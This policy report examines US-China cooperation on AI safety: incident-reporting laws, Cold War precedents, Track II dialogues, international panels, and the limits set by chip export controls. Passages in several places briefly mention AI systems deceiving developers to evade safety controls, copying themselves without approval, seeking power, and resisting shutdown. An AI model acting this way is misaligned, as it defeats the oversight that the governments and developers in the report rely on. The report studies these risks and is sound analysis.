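|---|---|---|---|
| China's framework | Precautions against AI escaping human control | The framework has no common numerical threshold | It has no penalties of its own |
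| Seoul commitments | Thresholds for severe risks, which may include loss of control | Each company | The company should stop, but no outside body can make it |
| White House accord | Monitoring and controls against unintended access | Each company | The company should fix the problem |
| California's law | Published precautions and reports of serious incidents | Each company | The state can seek a fine if a company breaks its duties |

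In May 2026, Chinese regulators issued a policy that covers agents in more detail. The Standard reports that it lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Under the policy, users should keep the final decision. A requirement to "improve" is hard to enforce without a test, so the planned mandatory standard is especially important.

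California's reporting rule has clearer triggers. Developers must report a loss of control that results in death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. They normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the incident threatens life. A deadline makes a late report easier to prove, but the state still depends heavily on the company recognising what happened. ITPro reported that California is also suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general says were 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The court has not yet decided whether that description is correct.

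Congress may create stronger federal rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

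Sheehan argues that the two countries do not need identical laws to become safer. But the governments will find it hard to learn from each other's safety tests if one counts forbidden answers and the other keeps its threshold secret.

Countries could agree more easily on a common format for reporting incidents than on a common limit on models, and each government could keep its own penalties. With nuclear power, countries similarly agreed to report accidents eight years before they agreed on general rules for preventing them.

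## Unofficial dialogues, expert reports and international bodies

Rivals can also cooperate without making an agreement with each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. Scientists can discuss an idea in private before either government has to accept or reject it, as they did at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. An international organisation can take help from both sides and run the work itself, as the World Health Organization did in its campaign against smallpox.

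### Pugwash and the black boxes

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a summer house. Seven were American, three Soviet and one Chinese. They were responding to a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, which asked scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons.

The participants spoke only for themselves, so a government could learn how the other side's experts reacted to an idea without making an offer. Soviet scientists needed official permission to travel, which made them less independent than the Americans but also made it likely that what they heard would reach the Kremlin.

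By 1962 talks on banning nuclear tests had stalled. Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, and Moscow saw such visits as a cover for spying. That September, at a Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed, automatic seismometers, which became known as black boxes. In December Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea, offering John F. Kennedy three of them on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year. But the Americans would not accept fewer than seven inspections, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 left underground tests legal.

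American scientists also used the conferences to argue against missile defences. In Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, explained that a defence would push the other side to build more missiles to get through it. Most Soviet participants disagreed, and Premier Alexei Kosygin still defended such systems when he met Lyndon Johnson in June 1967. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each only two defended sites. By then some influential Soviet scientists had accepted the American view. Cost and technical difficulty also gave the Soviet government reasons to accept limits, so it is hard to say how much the scientists' argument mattered.

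### Smallpox

Eradicating smallpox took far more resources than holding Pugwash meetings, including vaccine, vehicles and thousands of staff. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, that its members eradicate the disease worldwide. They agreed the next year but provided little money. WHO began a larger campaign in 1967, when an estimated 10 to 15 million people still caught smallpox each year. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, directed it for ten years. He later recalled that the head of WHO had expected the campaign to fail and wanted an American to share the blame.

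The Soviet Union donated about 1.4 billion doses of freeze-dried smallpox vaccine between 1958 and 1979. The United States contributed money and staff, and the American company Wyeth waived its royalties on a forked needle that made the vaccine supply go about four times as far. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested vaccine for WHO, so neither superpower had to judge the other's product. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

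Security officials had little reason to object. Smallpox vaccination dated from 1796, and scientists had published the method for drying the vaccine. A Soviet vaccine donation to India revealed no secrets and did not weaken the United States. Both superpowers had already eliminated the disease at home but still had to guard against imported cases, so both would save money if it disappeared.

American officials apparently did not know that Soviet military scientists were developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said it had stockpiled tonnes of the virus. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating. The eradication campaign was still worth it, since the disease had been killing around two million people a year, but it seemed so safe partly because the Soviet Union was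 hiding its weapons work.

A published test of whether an AI model stops when told to is about as harmless to share as a vaccine. Research on how to train a frontier model is riskier to share, and an international body would find it much harder to collect from both countries.

### The Beijing red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest AI equivalent of Pugwash. The US-based Safe AI Forum uses the dialogues to bring together leading researchers from China and Western countries. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 China Focus essay on a University of California San Diego website, Yaqi Li counts five sessions since October 2023. The sessions took place at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

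At the Beijing session in March 2024, participants signed a statement with five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks by themselves. They also should not be able to keep misleading their developers about whether they could do any of these things.

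The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who work in Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Two others were closer to the Chinese government: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who has led a government committee of experts on AI governance.

Two months later, the ministers who met in Seoul listed a model that replicates itself without explicit human approval as a severe AI risk. This is very close to the Beijing wording, although China did not join the ministers' statement. China's AI Safety Governance Framework mentioned self-copying AI that September. The timing suggests that the dialogue influenced both texts, but neither mentions it, and researchers had been warning about self-copying AI before March 2024.

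The Chinese framework also contained a weaker version of the idea. The scientists wanted limits that no system should cross, whereas the framework only listed dangers. The Shanghai AI Lab's own red lines were closer to what the scientists wanted. The lab also co-hosted the dialogue's Shanghai session in July 2025, the same month as its tests, which makes a connection more likely.

The dialogues' influence is harder to find in American federal policy. The June 2026 executive order sets a threshold only for cyber capabilities. Li writes that the researchers at these dialogues also advise their governments, but this seems truer of the Chinese participants. Two of the best-known Western signatories live outside the United States.

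### A glossary from Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They have held twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts. According to China Focus, the meetings continued through a pandemic, a trade war, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. Two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund the dialogue, so neither government can end it by cutting off money, though either could refuse to let its experts travel.

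The main product is a glossary from August 2024, which the two sides updated in January 2026. It lists American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side without merging them. A single agreed definition of each term would be more useful for an incident channel, but officials preparing for talks can at least use the glossary to see where a familiar word means something different in Beijing, as *anquan* does.

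Li considers the glossary more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terms, but finds no mechanism for passing its definitions to NIST. The experts who meet Chinese colleagues and those who advise Congress on competition with China mostly work in separate organisations with separate donors. Chinese institutes are closer to the state, so their researchers can reach officials more easily, but this closeness also makes American partners wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view. There were the same doubts about Moscow's scientists at Pugwash.

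Li recommends formal contacts between the dialogues and standards bodies, hiring participants into government, and regular briefings for policymakers. He wants Washington to treat the dialogues as a source of intelligence about Chinese thinking rather than as a concession. This argument is probably the most likely to persuade a sceptical Congress, but Chinese participants who read it might say less.

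### Research cooperation after official talks resumed

The essay mainly argues that American and Chinese cooperation on AI governance research grew after January 2025 while policy cooperation broke down. There is good evidence that research contacts survived. In March 2026, for example, members of the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI. Singapore also gave both sides a neutral place to meet. The first edition of the Singapore Consensus on safety research, in 2025, had 88 signatories from 11 countries, slightly fewer than the 2026 edition.

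It is less clear whether the contacts grew. Li lists meetings and publications but gives no count for the years before 2025, and the usual figures on co-authored papers stop at 2022. New forums may also attract people who already knew each other.

Cooperation on policy broke down in 2025. At the Paris AI summit in February, 61 signatories, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. Vice-President JD Vance criticised both regulation and cooperation with China at the summit. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

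The breakdown ended when Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May 2026, as MacCarthy and Schonander report. In September the governments named the dialogue and added an incident channel. Li had written earlier that no bilateral framework had followed the leaders' October 2025 meeting, and that none might follow under the Trump administration. Cooperation under Trump therefore did not have to be limited to a private network of researchers.

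The research network does not seem to have caused the change. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos the turning point in the push to restart talks. Mythos made the danger more concrete than any joint statement had. Researchers may still have influenced what the governments chose to discuss. American specialists on Chinese AI had proposed an exchange of best practices before Bessent said he expected one, though nobody has shown that he took the idea from them.

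### How experts write the reports

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, which both the United States and China attended. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Contributors to the 2026 edition included Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing.

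More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what to publish. At the UN's climate panel, governments have to approve the summary of each report line by line. That procedure is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to dispute later. Because the AI report doesn't need this approval, it can be quicker and blunter, but governments can ignore it more easily.

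China backed the 2026 edition, published in February. The United States had supported the first full edition a year earlier but declined to support this one. According to Bengio, American officials commented on earlier drafts and then chose not to sign. American researchers still contributed, but without their government's support, a Chinese official could not cite this edition in talks as something both governments had accepted.

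The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as non-political. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint its 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach.

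The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, after only about three months of work. The report's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It covers a wider range of subjects than the safety report, including education, human rights, culture and children. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, said the panel included a finding only if there was broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

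That rule makes each finding harder to dismiss, but it probably also keeps out early evidence about new dangers. The panel itself noted that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Fudan University published a favourable reading of the report, praising experts from different countries for agreeing so quickly on several core issues. The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because Bengio led both and they draw on much of the same research.

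The panel also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A common report may be the only technical advice those countries get that does not come from a company or a great power. The United States and China need it less because they have their own experts.

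### The contest over forums

In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote. The American resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, passed on 21 March, and the Chinese one, on helping countries build AI capacity, passed on 1 July. Both are non-binding and leave out military AI. The Chinese resolution also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, which echoes Beijing's complaints about American technology controls.

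By 2026 they were putting their effort into different places.

| Forum | Members | Results by early December 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Two resolutions, a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Opposed the panel | Calls the UN the main channel |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | A founding agreement | Did not join | Founded it and hosts it |
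| G20 | The largest economies | Non-binding principles for light regulation | Proposed the principles | Endorsed them |
| Pax Silica | The US and selected partners | A declaration on AI supply chains | Leads it | Is not a member |

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Its organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others, such as companies and researchers, ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A government with no AI industry may reasonably worry more about being left out than about a model escaping from a laboratory. Xinhua reported that the second session is due in New York in May 2027.

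China's delegate in Geneva said that the UN should remain the main channel and that countries should not have to take sides when choosing AI products, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Nine days after the session closed, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had first proposed in 2025. Its members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) described the organization as an effort to shape AI governance outside the UN system.

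Beijing does not accept that there is a contradiction. The founding agreement includes a promise to uphold the UN Charter. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, which fits what governments had asked for in Geneva. The published aims are general, though, and it is too early to tell whether the organisation will do any work on safety or mainly spread Chinese technology.

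The Trump administration has objected to global regulation but has sought international agreement on some principles. In September, at a meeting in North Carolina, it persuaded all G20 members, including China and Russia, to endorse the Carolina Principles. Under these, governments should regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new AI regulators, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Unanimity was probably easier because the principles are non-binding and mostly concern what governments should not do.

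At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reported. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch. Xi asked for coordination against security risks. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but the account described no mechanism for it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

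Trump's position is more consistent than it may sound. He will make arrangements with Beijing, which Washington can leave when it likes, but he rejects rules that many countries would write together. His government does join groups, but it prefers to choose the members. Four days before the speech, it signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains with nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

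### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit in December. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that he would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He cited the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 set up small working groups to agree on principles that each country then applied itself, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

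On 30 November Burnham gave a parliamentary committee more detail about what he calls the Manchester Compact, which he hopes leaders will agree to on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes four safeguards: people should stay in control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit. The AI Security Institute planned to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami meeting.

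Burnham relied on a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The institute also said it was highly uncertain, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

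The comparison with 2008 is only partly reassuring, because banks had already collapsed by then and the United States hosted the first crisis summit. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying an analysis by Politico, reported that officials expected the United States, China or both to resist any formal agreement on regulation. A member of parliament from Burnham's party said neither government had any idea what Britain wanted. Burnham's team had finished the four principles the weekend before the hearing.

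Some British officials would therefore start with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, and leave a formal agreement for later. This is compatible with the Carolina Principles, since existing bodies such as Britain's institute could do the independent checks without a new regulator. The timetable is a bigger problem, because Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but Enikos reported that detailed negotiation would not begin until 2027.

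### Everyone, or only those who matter most

The UN panel found that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. An agreement between the two would therefore cover 90 per cent of that computing power, and bringing in many more governments would add little to that share. Small groups can also discuss sensitive matters, because fewer people have to keep them confidential.

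Bodies that include every country have trouble agreeing on anything specific. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, as saying that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". The UN's telecommunications agency tried another approach in July by launching a commission of more than 40 leaders and executives, including some from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The commission can act without asking every government, but it has no regulatory role, and its organisers left out civil society groups.

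However, computing power is a better measure of who builds frontier AI than of who uses it or suffers from it. A criminal can run an open model in a country that took no part in the negotiations. The smallpox campaign had to include every country, because the disease could have spread again from any still infected. AI misuse is similar, although given the UN panel's finding on expertise, many governments would need help to do their part. Their citizens may also see no reason to obey rules that two rivals wrote without them.

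MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the US-China talks could gradually grow into a wider network of technical officials, as long as the network does not regulate. They would keep it separate from China's new organisation and from the American-led coalition on AI rules suggested at the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Starting with the US and China and adding other countries later makes sense for testing methods, which those countries can adopt without having helped to design them.

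A joint draft by two powers is a less suitable starting point for agreements that set limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began largely as a joint draft that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967, and most of the world eventually joined. India never has, because it objects to a treaty that lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Other governments could make the same complaint about an AI agreement that let Washington and Beijing keep the most capable models for themselves.

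## How trade, secrecy and domestic politics limit cooperation

Rival governments that both want an agreement can still fail to reach it because of a dispute over something else. Issue linkage means making progress on one matter depend on concessions on another. A government can offer cooperation as a reward, or cancel it to punish a rival when a stronger response would be too dangerous, as the United States did in the early 1980s when it cancelled much of its scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union. The US-China talks on AI face the same risk. Export controls and secrecy also limit what experts could do together, even if relations were good.

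### Eleven agreements and three crises

In the early 1960s, Moscow linked scientific cooperation to other disputes. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter of a study for the US Congress, explains that the Kennedy administration wanted to negotiate about space separately and hoped that cooperation would then spread to other areas. Soviet officials said the two countries had to settle other issues first, especially disarmament. They also had more to hide, because the Soviet Union did not clearly separate its civilian space programme from its military one. The two sides agreed on a few projects in 1962, but the Soviet weather data arrived late and were poor, and a joint study of space biology appeared only in 1975.

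Cooperation grew once relations improved. Between 1972 and 1974 the US and Soviet governments signed 11 agreements, on subjects that included space, health, farming and artificial hearts. After the earlier disappointment, NASA had insisted on specific tasks, although Soviet officials preferred general language. On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and for two days the crews visited each other and carried out five joint experiments. Critics called the $214 million project a "costly space circus" and argued that it had given away American technology. Its supporters replied that no significant technology had changed hands.

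Plans for a second joint mission, between the American Space Shuttle and a Soviet Salyut station, faded before the worst crises between the two countries. By 1978, disputes over human rights had strained relations, and the White House doubted that the United States should be seen as the Soviet Union's partner in another expensive spectacle.

Declassified papers in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* folder show that Washington cut back its exchanges with Moscow after successive crises. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, it greatly reduced funding for the exchanges and stopped all work under the agriculture agreement. When Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, Washington held Moscow responsible and let the agreements on space, energy, and science and technology expire in 1982. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September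 1983, Washington ended talks on renewing the transport agreement. By then, activity under the seven remaining agreements was less than 20 per cent of the 1979 level.

The cuts were very uneven.

| Agreement | American participation in 1982, as a share of 1979 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% | Renewed |
| Health and artificial hearts | 54% | Renewed |
| Transport | 50% | Lapsed after the airliner was shot down |
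| Environment | 45% | Renewed |
| Agriculture | 21% | Renewed, but without high-level meetings |
| Science and technology | 11% | Expired in July 1982 |
| Oceans | 5% | Renewed |
| Energy | 0% | Expired in June 1982 |

A programme could end even if it benefited the United States. American officials thought their country clearly gained more than the Soviet Union from the space agreement, yet they let it expire. Because it was the most famous of the 11 agreements, ending it sent a more visible message than ending one on housing would have. The health and environment agreements were just as old, but Washington extended them until 1987. These agreements rarely raised fears of helping the Soviet military. Intelligence agencies reviewed proposed projects, and officials cancelled or changed the few that seemed risky.

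Programmes that depended on senior officials suffered most from a ban on high-level contacts. The environment commission had no American co-chairman, which made even routine work difficult, and the agriculture agreement became little more than a way to exchange data. Physicists working under the atomic energy agreement mainly needed access to rare particle accelerators, and were still running long joint experiments in 1983 and 1984.

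A few projects outlasted their agreements. In December 1983, more than a year after the space agreement expired, a Soviet satellite carried American research equipment. US officials also suggested moving a project on special concretes from the expired science agreement to the housing agreement. The American participant had used what it learned to win a contract to build missile bases, so even housing research could have military uses.

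In 1982, 13 American scientists joined a research cruise on a Soviet ship, which saved the US oceans agency about $1.25 million, but participation in joint ocean research still fell further than in most other fields. State Department officials wrote that they had kept the structure of several agreements "while watching them atrophy". Keeping the structure made it easier to expand cooperation later. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually revived their space agreement and resumed joint work on space biology, as The Scientist's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open* reported.

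Unofficial contacts can also help governments restart talks they have cancelled. Sarah Beran was the top China official on the US National Security Council when Beijing suspended military talks in 2022. She said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that Americans used Track II meetings to suggest how the talks might resume and what they might cover. The governments then negotiated the details officially.

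### A science agreement without AI

The United States and China have had a science and technology agreement for decades. On 13 December 2024, after more than a year of negotiation and two temporary extensions, they renewed it for five years, counted from August 2024. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, lists climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality among the subjects the agreement covers. The agreement leaves out AI and semiconductors.

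The renewed US-China science and technology agreement covers only basic research and explicitly excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies, McKenzie (2024) reports in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*. According to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*, it also has new provisions to protect researchers and to make each side share data on equal terms. A State Department official gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the two governments would exchange, but the renewal still drew protest, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported.

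The exclusion obstructs joint research by government scientists. American and Chinese institutes that wanted to study why models deceive their testers, for example, would need a new framework agreement. Universities can still publish together, and the incident channel has a separate basis. Judging by the record of the 1980s, the negotiators probably made the agreement more durable by removing its most controversial subjects. But this left AI without the kind of working-level arrangement that kept some Soviet exchanges going between summits.

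### Access to American models

Restrictions on Anthropic's models affect joint testing and defence. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards to block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. MacCarthy and Schonander reported in July that the government had since lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

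American and Chinese testers therefore cannot run the same test on Mythos and compare results, but they can still discuss how to design such a test or practise on an open model. It is harder to find a substitute for Mythos in defensive work. If Mythos finds a flaw in software that both countries use, Chinese defenders have to wait for someone else to report it. The industry analyst Paul Triolo considers Chinese access to the best American models useful for defence but "politically radioactive" in Washington. The restriction has a reasonable purpose, since a model that finds flaws can also help an attacker use them, but it slows defenders too.

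The second dispute over models is about copying through distillation, in which a developer sends another model many prompts and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. By May 2026 the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. KPBS reported that in the weeks before the September summit, the administration accused Chinese companies of distilling American models and threatened sanctions. Beijing said that Washington was using a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI.

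Outsiders will find it hard to judge these accusations, because much of the evidence would be in the American companies' records of who used their models. But the suspicion is enough to discourage joint evaluations. Testers send a model thousands of prompts and keep the answers, as someone copying it would, so a company worried about copying has a reason to refuse them access. Sanctions would add a legal problem, since American institutes might need permission to work with the Chinese developer.

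### The chip rules of November 2026

The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computers containing such chips in other countries. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict these rentals.

Under the BIS rule described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will provide companies from China and certain other countries with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will also need one, because US officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on.

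Chinese companies may still rent foreign computers for recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, and may use data centres inside the United States, but the rule could still matter a great deal. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas rentals by the end of 2027 and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The effect will depend on how thoroughly Washington enforces the rule.

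The rule makes shared research infrastructure less practical, since a joint computing cluster in Singapore, for example, might need an American licence. It also complicates verification. If China declared how much computing power its companies had, American officials could use the figures to judge how well their controls were working and where chips were still getting through. Beijing would then have a reason to hide the same information that an agreement on large training runs would require it to reveal.

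China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November that the rules ran counter to understandings between the two leaders and that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

### Can safety talks stay separate from chips?

Several American experts, including Sheehan and Chris McGuire, disagree about the purpose of the talks but agree that chips should not be part of them. McGuire says that even tighter controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington should not use the safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do, for instance by giving China better chips in exchange for restrictions on its open models.

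Beijing has tended to treat AI and trade as connected. In September its Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round of talks covered tariffs and investment. Western press reports in November still described the first AI dialogue as upcoming, so the two sides may not count the same meetings. After the chip rules, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries.

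China's position has a serious argument behind it, that a country which accepts limits while it is behind may never catch up. Such a country will be especially suspicious if the one proposing the limits is also cutting off its supplies. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the talks for GovAI, a research organisation, thinks China may see ambitious AI deals as a covert way to contain its rise. He compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity rather than negotiating from a weaker position. The argument is much less convincing for an exchange on testing, which would leave China free to keep catching up.

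Not all Chinese scholars support linking talks on AI risk to talks on chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that dealing with chips in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", TAG24 reported. His Tsinghua colleague Xiao wanted both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting, which would link the two subjects only through timing.

November 2026 tested these views, because new controls and talks between the presidents came in the same week.

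| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Bessent says he expects to exchange testing practices | |
| 16–17 November | Issues the chip rules | Threatens countermeasures |
| 19 November | Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen | Promises more cooperation on AI |
| 20 November | Bessent announces the understanding on military AI | |
| 24 November | | Extends its pause on a ban on mineral exports |
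| 25–26 November | Announces plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China | Calls for dialogue and reserves the right to respond |

Advocates of separation can point out that Beijing did not cancel anything. In his interview on 20 November, Bessent described the military understanding and also said that Chinese remote access to chips "has been curtailed", according to The Straits Times. He saw no contradiction between the two. The Commerce Department said that the National Security Council and the Treasury, which Bessent runs, had directed the writing of the chip rules.

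Linkage continued, but it connected chips with minerals rather than with AI safety. The Business Times described a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. Stopping gallium exports would hurt American industry and put far more pressure on Washington than cancelling a meeting of AI experts, which may have protected the AI talks.

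Beijing had other reasons for restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option". She thought divisions within Trump's administration were behind the new controls, so China had an incentive to stay close to the president. On 23 November Trump had also helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, return as head of Nvidia less than two weeks after Huang resigned.

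A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the minerals decision a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The goodwill was limited, because exporters still need licences and may not supply the US military. The extension was also for only two months, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, noted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

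Neither government had announced a technical exchange by early December, so none of this tested whether one would survive a chip dispute. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and its collapse could still end an AI dialogue held under the same mechanism. The two governments could reduce this risk by giving the experts a separate arrangement with a later expiry date.

### Which subjects might survive

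Kimmel asked 13 people on which subjects progress was possible despite the tension, and published their answers in the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September summit. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues about it.

They scored 12 subjects from 1 to 5 in two ways. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would lead to meaningful progress, and value meant the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Four subjects did best when Kimmel combined the scores:

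- the risk that models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were more pessimistic about achieving it. They gave only two subjects a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed a statement, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every subject. The former officials know more about how government talks fail, though they may know less about the technology.

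The sample is too small to support a precise ranking. In a group of seven, one person who answers 5 instead of 3 raises the average by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel chose the participants from his own contacts and some referrals, so they may think alike. The former officials were all American and could only estimate what Beijing would accept. Three of the four leading topics also overlap, since a terrorist seeking a pathogen would fall under all three.

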